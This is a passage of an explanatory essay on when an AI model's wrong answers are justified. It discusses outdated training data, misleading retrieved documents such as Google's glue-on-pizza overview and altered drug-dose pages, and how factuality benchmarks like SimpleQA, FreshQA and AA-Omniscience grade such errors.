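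Outdated answers are harder to justify when a tool can search, since anyone can look up a retraction notice. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Hammer (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Each tool had to survey the paper's topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, identify whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for research, did not do so for any. In eight of the 15 cases, SciSpace's topic overview included a retracted paper without a warning. Hammer could not tell whether the tools failed to find the notices or found them and did not use them, but under the easy-search standard the answers would be unjustified either way.

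### Overruled precedent

When a court overrules a decision, that decision stays in the records, along with every later judgment that relied on it. From 1992, under *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, American courts asked whether an abortion law placed an "undue burden" on women seeking an abortion before the fetus was viable. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in June 2022. Federal courts now apply rational basis review, a much more lenient test under which a law generally stands if it could reasonably serve a legitimate purpose.

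More than a year after *Dobbs* overturned *Casey*, the legal research tool Lexis+ AI still gave the undue burden standard as current law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) report in *Hallucination-Free?* that the tool cited a real case that no court had overturned, but relied on that case's description of *Casey*. They call the answer a hallucination because they use the word for any answer that is false or wrongly claims a source's support. It was not a hallucination in the narrower sense used here, since it was based on a real document. It was still unjustified, because LexisNexis, the tool's maker, said the tool had access to the company's full collection of case law, and *Dobbs* was one of the best-known rulings in decades.

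A model without search whose data ended in December 2021 would have been right to give the undue burden standard "as of 2021". Law is closer to the Olympics than to medicine here, because the old answer was correct until the court changed the law. But the Supreme Court had agreed in May 2021 to hear *Dobbs*, so a careful answer would have mentioned the pending case.

Magesh and colleagues found a plainer failure in a question about police searches in California. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* on this point. Westlaw's research tool made a similar error that was harder to see, because it stated rules from overruled cases without naming the cases. The researchers suspect that the software hid citations to cases that Westlaw had marked as no longer good law.

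These examples do not show how often such errors happen. The researchers ran the *Casey* question as a trial before assembling their main set of about 200 questions, so it is not in their results. One group of 70 questions covered overturned cases along with recent developments and differences between courts. Across the whole set, the three legal tools gave answers that were false or misused a source 17% to 33% of the time. The tests took place by May 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a second version of its tool, so these rates may no longer apply.

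### Popular misconceptions

A claim can be widely repeated without ever having been an expert consensus. Many books and websites say that people use only 10% of their brains, but neuroscientists never established this. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly, measures errors of this kind and calls them imitative falsehoods. Models learn them by imitating what people write, and the paper predicted that larger models would probably still make them.

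An imitative falsehood is not justified just because it is common in the training data. Most people who repeat the claim that we use only 10% of our brains heard it from someone else and never checked it, so a thousand repetitions may be little more evidence than one. The same data contain textbooks and articles by people who study the brain. A model has good reason to give these specialists more weight, just as it should favour accurate news reports over conspiracy websites about Obama's birthplace.

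To find out whether a view was a consensus, a grader should check the guidelines, textbooks and systematic reviews of the time instead of counting mentions. Counting is more useful for everyday facts that no experts study, provided the sources are independent of one another.

An expert consensus can later become a popular misconception. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and excess acid. In 1982 the Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, in patients' stomachs, and in 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried it. A model trained only on text from before 1980 would have been justified in blaming stress, but one trained on text up to 2025 would not, even though many people still believe that stress is the cause.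 A grader who only counted web pages repeating the claim might miss this difference.

### Knowing how often findings fall

It can be fair to fault a model for sounding too certain about a view that every expert shared, even though nobody could have told it which consensus would collapse. Researchers have published studies of how often experts in a field reverse themselves, so a model can learn that rate and set its confidence accordingly. An insurer does the same when it bases premiums on how often houses burn down, without knowing which ones will.

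Vladika and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the conclusions of 20% to 30% of Cochrane reviews changed over time. A model with only that figure as evidence should be about 70% to 80% confident that an old conclusion still stands. Suppose it gives 100 such conclusions, each with 75% confidence, and 25 have changed. The model is wrong 25 times, but its confidence matches its evidence. If it had presented all 100 as settled, it would have been overconfident about each one, including the 75 that had not changed.

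The right rate is hard to choose. In Vladika and colleagues' data, the verdict changed for a third of the questions that Cochrane reviewed more than once. This probably overstates the risk for reviews in general, because reviewers are more likely to return to a question when new evidence appears. Many of the changes were also from "not enough information" to a firm verdict. Firm verdicts that later changed account for 275 of the 1,535 questions, or about 18%. That isn't quite the right rate for a model either, because the total includes questions whose earlier verdict wasn't firm.

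A general rate is also only a starting point. A model that attached the same 25% doubt to the claim that smoking causes lung cancer would be badly wrong, because decades of independent evidence support it. A conclusion drawn from a few small trials deserves more doubt than average. Medical reviewers usually state how certain they consider the evidence, and a model that has read the review can include this in its answer. If it changes "low-certainty evidence suggests" to "studies show", the answer is too confident even if no later review contradicts it.

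## Answers misled by retrieved documents

In May 2024 Google put AI Overviews, short answers from a language model, above its search results for users across the United States. Fortune (2024) reported that one overview suggested that a user "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" to keep the cheese on a pizza. Others recommended eating rocks, and Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the suggested amount was one to three a day.

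The model took the glue answer from a joke on a discussion forum and the rocks answer from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of that month, explains how the satire got into the results. Practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before, and hardly any web pages discussed the question seriously. But a geological software company had republished the satire on its website, and the overview "faithfully linked" to that page.

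According to Google, AI Overviews show only information that top web results back up, so they generally don't hallucinate. That is correct in the narrow sense of "hallucinate" used here, since a retrieved document supported each answer. The answers were still not justified, because a model's evidence also includes its training data, which must have contained plenty of text about what people can safely eat. One web page was far too weak to outweigh that text.

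A grader should also check that the system really gave such an answer. The system's log is much better evidence of this than a screenshot on social media. Google says that people shared many faked screenshots, including some in which overviews seemed to give dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy.

### A wrong figure in a reliable source

A model is harder to fault when it repeats a plausible error from a source that is usually right. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, created such errors by changing facts in real documents, including some from UpToDate, a medical reference website that many clinicians use. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for adults with agitation. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. The table shows its answers after it read different versions of the page.

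| Dose given in the page | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (the original) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o twice replaced its own figure with a moderately higher dose from a medical page. The first, 30 mg, was right, and the second, 45 mg, was wrong. If its input showed that the page came from UpToDate, and no other information it had ruled out 45 mg, its evidence for the wrong answer was almost as good as its evidence for the right one. The answer "UpToDate gives a maximum of 45 mg" would then be justified. Adding that this is more than double the model's own figure would be better still, because a patient could be harmed if the page is wrong.

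The 300 mg page came from the same source, but the dose was so far from anything the model expected that repeating it would have been unreasonable. A good source makes a claim more credible, but some claims are still too implausible to believe.

### The odds that the document is right

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, set out the choice between a document and a model's memory as a calculation. They consider conflicts in which the two give different answers, so that at most one is right and both may be wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the document is right and not the memory are:

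(share of conflicts in which the document is right ÷ share in which memory is right) × (probability of this evidence if the document is right ÷ its probability if memory is right)

The first factor is the prior, which depends on how reliable the system's documents and the model's memory usually are. The second is the evidence about this particular conflict, such as who published the page.

Suppose that when a retrieved document conflicts with the model's memory, the document is right 80% of the time, memory is right 15% of the time, and both are wrong the other 5%. The prior odds are 80 to 15, or about 5.3 to 1, in favour of the document. Now suppose the document is a self-published page, and such pages are ten times as likely to turn up when memory is right as when the document is right. The odds then fall by a factor of ten, to about 0.53 to 1, so memory is nearly twice as likely to be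 right as the document.

That does not make memory reliable, because both could still be wrong. If such pages are equally common when both are wrong and when only memory is right, the probabilities change as follows.

| | Before considering who published the page | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The document is right | 80% | 29% |
| Memory is right | 15% | 54% |
| Both are wrong | 5% | 18% |

The evidence supports an answer that gives both claims and indicates which one seems more likely. It doesn't justify repeating the self-published page as fact, or stating only what the model remembers, which would be false nearly half the time. The scoring rule determines how sure a model must be before it should give a single answer.

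The prior is the hardest number to estimate. A hospital's own guidelines will be right much more often than randomly selected web pages, but Pham and Tran point out that no one can tell from a single question which kind of collection a system uses. A grader should therefore record what the developer told the model about its documents. If the developer described them in the prompt as a checked medical library, the model had good reason to trust them, and the developer is responsible if the description was false.

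### Why a fixed rule fails

Developers often avoid this calculation by choosing a rule in advance, such as "trust the document". Pham and Tran show that no such rule can be best everywhere. The invented example below uses their scoring, which gives 1 point for a right answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. In it, the model's memory is right on 60 of every 100 questions, whatever the documents contain.

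| Documents that are right | Score for trusting the document | Score for trusting memory |
|---|---|---|
| 90 in 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 60 in 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 in 100 | −40 | 20 |

Trusting the document is clearly better in the top row and clearly worse in the bottom row. Each fixed rule's score is a straight line when plotted against the share of documents that are right. A system that is given this share can switch rules where the lines cross, so it does at least as well as either rule everywhere. It can do better still if it also has evidence about individual documents.

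The size of the disagreement between a document and the model's memory does not indicate which is right. The AdaCAD method compares the model's predictions with and without the document, then pushes the answer further towards the document the more the predictions differ, whether or not the document is right. Pham and Tran tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on questions that came with wrong information. The average push was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

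In 267 of these cases, the model answered correctly without help. When given the false information alone, it answered wrongly 19.9% of the time and often declined to answer. AdaCAD raised the error rate to 69.7%, though it had the best score of all the methods when the information was right.

When a retrieved document conflicts with the model's memory, the model has evidence on both sides to weigh, but the conflict alone gives a grader no reason to favour either source.

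### Changing the facts and keeping the question

To separate what a model knows from what it reads, Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE. It takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database, and gives them to the model as a list. Each question appears with four versions of the list:

- the right facts;
- the same facts with one missing, so that the list no longer contains the answer;
- facts changed to point to a wrong answer;
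- the right facts and the wrong ones together.

They tested 13 methods on 675 questions with two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Scores could range from −100, if every answer was wrong, to 100. The table shows some of the Qwen results.

| Method | Right facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that follow the facts or leave the choice to the model | 64 to 72 | −57 to −74 |
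| Astute RAG, which starts from the model's memory | 40 | −8 |
| GenRead, which ignores the supplied facts | 1 | −2 |

Across both models, most methods that read the facts scored between −36 and −74 when the facts were wrong. The plain Llama reader was an exception, scoring −19.1.

Many of these errors were not justified, because the model had the knowledge to avoid them. On questions it could answer on its own, the Qwen model was right only 8.2% of the time after reading false facts. When Pham and Tran asked it to write down what it knew about the facts before answering, it was right 67.0% of the time. Some of the false facts were also absurd, such as one list that named George Washington as a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. The benchmark used Washington as the wrong answer in 101 of the 675 lists, and Qwen did even worse on those than on the others when it was not asked to write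 down what it knew first.

Pham and Tran's system turns the model's notes into separate claims, each with a confidence, and compares them with the supplied facts. The user must also tell it how often the facts are right. When one in four lists of facts was completely right, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, against 29.4 for the best alternative; with Llama, it scored 35.0 against 27.5. The comparison is not quite even, because the other methods had no setting for how often the facts were right. Pham and Tran trained the system on GRACE questions, so they warn that it is likely to do less well elsewhere.

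The system did worse when the model lacked the knowledge to check what it read. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, where Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the legal text. On a set of GRACE questions that the model knew little about, the system only matched the best alternative.

The same document can justify an error by one model but not by another, because the models may have different background information. A model with no other information about a statute can reasonably repeat a mistake from a normally reliable legal text.

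### Finding out what the model knew

The obvious test is to ask the model the same question in a new chat without the document. Asking several times helps, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary its guesses. Pham and Tran's system does this six times and gives more weight to claims that recur.

A model that answers wrongly in the new chat may still have had reason to doubt the document. When Pham and Tran removed a fact from the list, the model's notes included it in 37.8% of the cases where the model had failed to answer the question unaided. When they changed a fact, the model marked the change as wrong in its notes 78.4% of the time but gave the correct fact only 37.3% of the time. A model can often tell that something is wrong without knowing what is right, and it should then say so or decline to answer. A grader should therefore also ask the model about the document's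 specific claims. The notes sometimes contained false statements too, so one objection from the model is not enough to show that it knew a claim was wrong.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a larger set of 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They looked at cases where a model first answered correctly without a document and then received one with a false answer.

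| Model | Switched to the false answer | Kept its right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave some other answer. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Wu and colleagues also put far more errors in their documents than a real system would normally encounter.

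Their findings about when models switched answers are more useful to a grader. Models were less likely to accept a false answer the further it was from the truth, and less likely to switch the more confidence they had in their own answer. Both tendencies are sensible. For example, GPT-4o could not correctly name the tennis player Whitney Jones's partner at a 2007 tournament. It accepted the wrong name "Sandra Gumulya" from an altered page. When the page said "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it gave the correct name, "Sandy Gumulya", apparently by working it out from the silly one. Accepting "Sandra" was justified, because the name looked normal and the model had no better information.

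Some of the benchmark's gold answers are doubtful. One gives about 49 seconds as the Olympic record for skating 10,000 metres, which would require an average speed of over 700 kilometres an hour. A grader should check the gold answer before concluding that a document misled the model.

The prompt also affects how closely a model follows a document. Wu and colleagues found that models followed the document more when told to use only the document than when asked to use "reasonable judgment" about what they knew. If a developer forbids a model to use its own knowledge, an answer such as "The document gives 300 mg" does what the developer asked, but the model still should not present 300 mg as a safe dose.

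### When several documents disagree

Most search systems give a model several documents, which may conflict with one another or with the model's memory. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 questions with an average of about nine search results each, and had experts classify the disagreements. Outdated information caused the conflict in 62 cases and misinformation in only five.

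This count leaves out false documents that no other search result contradicted, so it does not show that false documents are a minor problem. If every result had repeated the same error, or only one page had addressed the question, the experts would have recorded no conflict. That was roughly the situation with the question about eating rocks. Cattan and colleagues also chose their questions from collections likely to produce disagreement, so the proportions do not describe ordinary searches.

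One of the five cases concerned the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. One page gave its release date as 30 May 2017. Another gave 4 April as the premiere and 30 May as the finale. A model given only the first, incorrect page would have been justified in answering 30 May, since the page looked ordinary and the mistake was small. A model given both pages could have inferred that the first had probably confused the finale with the premiere. One model instead reported that the season premiered in April and "was released" in May, as if both pages were right.

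Documents can also disagree without any of them being wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a 500-question dataset that combines false documents with questions that have more than one right answer. If a user asks when Michael Jordan was born, for example, one document correctly gives 1963 for the basketball player, another correctly gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third falsely gives 1998 for the basketball player.

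A model has to list every valid answer and leave out the false ones. The best standard method, using Llama 3.3 70B, did this for 32.6% of the questions. Some of the failures were answers that left out a valid date, so false documents may not have caused all of them. Results got worse when some answers had more supporting documents than others. A grader who counted documents could also go wrong, because the professor's correct birth year may appear on only one page.

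### Repetition and independence

As with popular misconceptions, repetition is weak evidence unless the sources are independent, but it can still sway a model. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on documents from made-up sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source reversed that preference.

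Suppose a user asks which of 50 air purifiers is best, and the model initially gives each one a 1 in 50 chance, or odds of 1 to 49. The model then finds five reviews that recommend the same purifier. An honest reviewer is three times as likely to recommend that purifier if it is the best as if it is not.

| Where the five reviews came from | Odds that the purifier is the best | Probability |
|---|---|---|
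| Five reviewers who each tested it | 243 to 49 | 83% |
| One reviewer whose text appears on five websites | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| The manufacturer | 1 to 49 | 2% |

With five separate tests, the model can multiply the odds by three for each test. Copies of a test add no further evidence. The manufacturer would have praised its product whether or not it was good, so its reviews are no evidence of the product's quality.

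*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that models can judge sources. In its system, a language model scores each document on five qualities, including authority and how recent it is, and the scores are combined. In 200 factual conflicts, the system picked the same document as human judges 82.7% of the time, compared with 53.4% for a random choice. Leaving out agreement with the other documents lowered the system's match with human judges by only 2.1 points. This fits the purifier example, though it comes from one test in which most conflicts were between two or a few documents. When documents conflict with the model's memory, the system always follows the documents, so it could still make the rocks error.

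Developers' claims about such systems need checking. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, TCR, reduced the rate at which misleading documents overrode a model's knowledge by 29.3 percentage points. But TCR scored 17.0 with Llama in Pham and Tran's test on GRACE, compared with 27.5 for the plain reader. Pham and Tran had to retrain TCR and fix faults in its published code, so their version may not match the original. Still, a grader can't assume that a system with such a method used its documents well.

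### Pages planted to mislead

Some people publish false pages so that search systems will find and repeat them. Whether a model's answer was justified depends on whether the model could have detected the deception, not on the publisher's intention.

Suppose the purifier's manufacturer wrote all five reviews and put them on websites that looked independent. If the reviews appeared in the same week, shared whole sentences and linked to the same shop, the model had good reason to treat them as advertising and was not justified in recommending the purifier as the best. But if the manufacturer copied the style of established reviewers and left no visible connection between the sites, a model that trusted the reviews might have made a reasonable error. It should still have been less confident than the 83% in the table, because sellers often plant reviews and the training data contain many reports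 of this.

The product may be at fault even if the model is not. Its developer can check which websites the search tool treats as reliable, and may be able to see that one company registered all five, which the model cannot infer from the text. After the glue and rocks answers, Google limited the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users in its overviews. Such fixes improve the evidence the model receives without changing the model.

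The copies of retrieved documents in the evidence record matter most here, because the owner of a planted page may change or delete it. If the record contains only a web address, a later reader may find a harmless page and conclude that the model invented its answer.

### Naming the source or stating the claim

As with the 2014 Cochrane review, a model can report a source's claim without endorsing it. For example, "The Onion says that people should eat a rock a day" is true even though the advice is wrong.

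One of the scores in *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adopting an answer from only reporting it. For questions with a single right answer, a response gets credit only if it adopts that answer as its own conclusion, so quoting it or attributing it to a source is not enough. Evidence-based grading can use the same distinction for false answers.

Pham and Tran's system separates retrieved claims from the model's own knowledge by answering in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." The user can then see that the claims conflict and where each came from. This format is most useful when the evidence on each side is about equally strong, as with the self-published page. It would be misleading in the example about eating rocks, because putting satire beside medical knowledge would make the satire look like a serious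 opinion.

A model that names its source can still be responsible for the source's claim. If a user asks how to keep cheese on a pizza and the model replies, "According to one forum user, you can add glue", the user will probably take this as a suggestion. A link alone does even less to remove that responsibility. The overview about rocks linked to its source, but readers who didn't follow the link couldn't tell that the source was a joke.

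The name also has to help the user judge how far to trust the claim. "According to UpToDate" does this for a doctor, but "according to online sources" could refer to five careful tests or five copies of an advertisement.

### Questions to ask about the document

A grader can use these questions to judge a false answer that came from a document. The model should have been able to find the relevant facts in the document, in the prompt or through an easy search.

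| Question | Makes the error more reasonable | Makes it less reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Was the source credible on this subject? | A medical reference work on a drug dose | A forum post or satire |
| Was it independent? | The publisher had nothing to gain | The page was selling something |
| Was it dated, and recent enough? | A current page about a fact that changes | An old or undated page about such a fact |
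| Did anything corroborate it? | Separate sources agreed | Other pages disagreed, or only copied it |
| Did it clash with what the model knew? | The model knew little, or its knowledge could be out of date | The model knew well that the claim was false |
| Did the answer name the source? | It reported what the source said | It stated the claim as fact |

The questions affect one another, so a grader should not simply count the answers in each column. A recent date can explain why a document conflicts with what the model learned in training, but only if the fact could have changed. A model with old training data would not be justified in rejecting a retrieved news report of Maduro's capture just because that data described him as president. But a recent date would not explain an article's claim that rocks are safe to eat, because their safety does not change over time.

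How much checking a model should do depends on the claim. For the date of a television premiere, one ordinary page is usually enough. If a single page gives an unusually high drug dose, the model has reason to doubt it and search again. If the model had a search tool and repeated the dose without looking further, its answer was not justified.

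## How existing benchmarks mark justified wrong answers

Most people who compare models look at benchmark scores rather than read an evidence record for every answer. Most benchmarks give a justified wrong answer the same mark as a made-up one. The main exceptions are tests of whether a model keeps to a given document. An answer can pass these tests by repeating the document's mistake, however absurd, so they don't measure justification either.

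The result depends mostly on what the grader compares the answer with. Five well-known benchmarks use the truth, as their makers recorded it:

- TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false.
- SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions with a single correct answer each. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built it at OpenAI.
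- SimpleQA Verified is a corrected selection of 1,000 of those questions, by Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*.
- FreshQA has 600 questions, many about facts that change. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, undertook to keep its gold answers up to date.
- AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, deduct a point for each wrong answer.

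FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) check long answers by splitting them into separate claims. FActScore compares each claim with a fixed source, usually Wikipedia, while SAFE has a language model search Google for support.

FACTS Grounding and FaithEval give the model a document to work from. To pass FACTS Grounding, a response must answer the request and make only claims the document supports. Some of FaithEval's documents contradict common knowledge, and in those cases FaithEval counts the document's answer as correct.

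### Three answers under each set of rules

Three justified wrong answers, all adapted from earlier examples, show the differences:

- Later event: a developer has left the date 1 October 2023 in the prompt. In December 2024 a user asks where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model answers "Tokyo".
- Abandoned consensus: a model with data up to June 2022 says of probiotics for premature babies, "Reviews so far indicate that they work, though new trials could change that." The gold answer, from the 2023 review, is that the evidence is too uncertain.
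- Misleading document: a model reads an altered page from UpToDate, the medical reference site, and answers that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine is 45 mg. The original page says 30 mg.

The table supposes that each benchmark asked the question, even if its makers would have left it out.

| Benchmark | "Tokyo" | "Reviews indicate that they work" | "45 mg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | False | False | False |
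| SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| FreshQA | No credit | No credit | No credit |
| AA-Omniscience | Incorrect, loses a point | Incorrect, loses a point | Incorrect, loses a point |
| FActScore | Supported by an old copy of Wikipedia, unsupported by a new one | Depends on the copy | Unsupported |
| SAFE | Unsupported | Probably unsupported, unless the search finds only old reviews | Unsupported |
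| FACTS Grounding | No document to test against | No document to test against | Pass |
| FaithEval | No document to test against | No document to test against | Pass |

The same answer, "45 mg", fails in the first six rows and passes in the last two. A reader who saw only one score would think the model had made a mistake if that score measured factual accuracy, or had done well if it measured faithfulness.

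Faithfulness tests are useful because a lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract, for example, wants to know what that contract says, even if its terms are unusual. But these tests don't account for the model's training data, and other answers about olanzapine show what they miss.

| Dose in the page | Model's answer | Truth-based grading | Faithfulness test | Evidence-based grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
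| 45 mg | 45 mg | Wrong | Pass | Justified, if nothing else the model knew ruled it out |
| 45 mg | 30 mg | Right | Fail | Supported only if the model had good evidence for 30 mg |
| 300 mg | 300 mg | Wrong | Pass | Not justified, because the dose is so implausible |

FActScore and SAFE don't measure justification either, because they test claims against a source that the checker chose, which may differ from the evidence the model had.

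### Hedged and dated answers

Hedging does little to improve a model's score on these benchmarks. The instructions for SimpleQA's language-model grader include an example answer that one of Barack Obama's children may be called James, with a recommendation to check "since this could change over time". The instructions class this answer as incorrect, so a false answer with a warning that it may be out of date gets the same grade as one without.

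Haas and colleagues kept this rule but changed another. The grading instructions include an answer suggesting that Obama's daughters are Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. The original SimpleQA grades this answer as incorrect, while SimpleQA Verified grades it as not attempted because the model never settles on one pair. The change stops models from gaining by listing guesses. But suppose a model has good evidence for one candidate and weak evidence for another. Its answer is graded as incorrect if it says which is likelier and turns out to be wrong, but only as not attempted if it lists both without choosing, even though the list tells the user less.

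Wording has a similar effect in AA-Omniscience. In one of its sample answers, the model is "not aware" of who proposed a certain thought experiment, but suggests that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader should count this as not attempted, so it loses no points. By the same reasoning, "I don't know, but it could be Tokyo or Paris" would lose no points, while "Probably Tokyo" would lose one. Models also have little room to explain their answers, because they are prompted to give "JUST the answer (no explanation)" unless they don't know it.

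FreshQA can mark down a model for attaching a date to an answer, even when the answer is true. In its Relaxed mode, graders mainly check the primary answer, while in its Strict mode every claim must be accurate and current. One model, asked how many countries belong to the United Nations, replied that there were 193 as of its knowledge cutoff in September 2021. That was still the right number, but the answer passed only the Relaxed mode because it left unclear whether the number was current. A similar reply that Ali Daei was the first footballer to score 100 international goals passed both modes because that fact cannot change over time.

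Vu and colleagues wanted to know whether a user would get a current answer, and the rule makes sense for that purpose. But a model can also lose credit for saying how old its information is. In 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored much lower in the Strict mode, mainly because they declined to answer or gave outdated answers, often with a reminder of their knowledge cutoff.

A model can also get full marks by luck when its evidence is out of date. *Succession* was the most recent winner of the Emmy award for best drama series when Vu and colleagues wrote their questions, and it had also won in 2020. They point out that a model trained in 2021 could have given the right answer from its old data.

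### Choosing questions that avoid the problem

SimpleQA mostly avoids justified errors by using questions where they are unlikely. Every answer had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*, for example, had to name the season. The answers also had to be available by 31 December 2023. SimpleQA includes only questions that two people, working independently, answered the same way.

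These rules remove most answers that later events could make outdated. Only models whose training data end before December 2023 may still face a question about something they could not have known. The standard test also gives models no documents, so no document can mislead them.

*FACTS Parametric* tests what models remember. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), its questions either concern facts that don't change, such as the capital of France, or specify a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" Wikipedia must also support every answer, which makes it likely that the models saw the answer in training. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to be a failure to recall.

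Jackson and colleagues made the opposite choice for AA-Omniscience. They prefer recent sources because they want to reward recent knowledge, and they consider it reasonable that this puts models with older data at a disadvantage. The effect was small at launch in November 2025, when fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information first published that year. Still, a model that loses a point on one of those questions may have given the answer its evidence supported.

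One of their measures, the "hallucination rate", is the share of questions a model answered incorrectly, out of all those it did not get fully right. For GPT-5 at its high setting, it was 81%. The name obscures the fact that the rate includes any justified errors, which are not hallucinations in the narrow sense used here. Bang and colleagues, who define hallucination similarly, accordingly describe SimpleQA as a test of factuality.

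Careful selection doesn't remove every justified error, because reliable sources sometimes disagree. Wei and colleagues found that History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A model that had learned the date from one of them could be marked wrong because the gold answer came from the other. Haas and colleagues later looked for such conflicts, removing 145 questions and correcting others.

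All this makes SimpleQA a fairer test of memory. But its scores don't measure how well a model handles facts that change, because it has almost no questions about them.

### Judging by confidence in HalluScore

In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) do take account of how a model presents a false answer. They wrote and collected 827 questions in Arabic, put them to 17 models and had people label the answers. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model states it confidently, but only as an error if the model expresses uncertainty or hesitation.

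This rule separates cautious errors from confident ones but ignores the evidence. "Perhaps Cape Town" would count only as an error, although nothing supported it. "Tokyo", stated flatly by a model whose prompt said it was October 2023, would count as a hallucination. To use the rule for justified errors, a grader would also have to check what evidence the model had.

There is also an exception for phrases such as "many people believe", which the labellers had to mark as hallucinations. This rule stops a model from repeating a misconception while seeming not to endorse it, but it could also cause accurate reports to be marked as hallucinations. For instance, "Many people believe that cracking your fingers causes arthritis" is true, and a model might go on to explain that the belief is wrong.

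Alansari and Luqman asked the models to answer briefly and "without additional details", which may have discouraged the hedges that their rule rewards. GPT-5 had the lowest factual hallucination rate (25.2%), and the Arabic model Noon had the highest (85.0%). Some of the difference could come from how readily each model hedges in a short answer.

One benchmark question asks for the rate of value-added tax in Qatar in 2025. Naming the year keeps the gold answer stable, but a model whose training data end in 2023 can only draw on what governments had announced by then. It could report a planned rate correctly and still not match the gold answer.

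They also dropped any question from their first pool on which two or fewer of the 17 models hallucinated, and SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Models often fail on such questions because the facts are obscure. But many models may also give the same wrong answer because the same sources misled them, or because the gold answer is wrong. Selecting for difficulty could therefore raise the share of errors that were justified.

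### Gold answers that go out of date

Gold answers can also become outdated. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still gives China as the world's most populous country, though India has since passed it. A model therefore gets credit for answering "China" but not for answering "India".

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in five popular benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, whose correct answers can change. They searched the web for the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025, then compared these with the gold answers and with the answers of eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama and Qwen.

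| Benchmark | Time-sensitive share of all questions | Time-sensitive questions with an outdated gold answer | Time-sensitive questions where a current answer was marked wrong, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2% to 19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6% to 17.1% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5% to 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1% to 23.1% |
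| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5% to 22.5% |

The last two columns are shares of the time-sensitive questions only. In TriviaQA, just 2.2% of questions are time-sensitive, so the 37.1% figure is less than 1% of the whole benchmark. The equivalent share in TruthfulQA is about 7%. The highest figure in the last column, 24.1%, is for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions and equals about 2.5% of that benchmark. This is enough to change the order of two closely matched models, but not to explain a large gap between models.

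People checked 105 of the current answers and accepted 89.5%, so roughly one in ten may have been wrong, and a wrong one could make a sound gold answer look outdated. Some answers that Jiang and colleagues treat as current may also be old, because the language model that decided when the search had found enough was instructed to accept information "even if the data is not the most recent".

Their figures also conflict with one another. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions and the gold answer on 73.3%. These add up to 151.1%, so it must have matched both on at least 51.1% of the questions, and the gold answers to those were still current. At most 48.9% of the gold answers could therefore have been outdated, but the reported figure is 63.8%.

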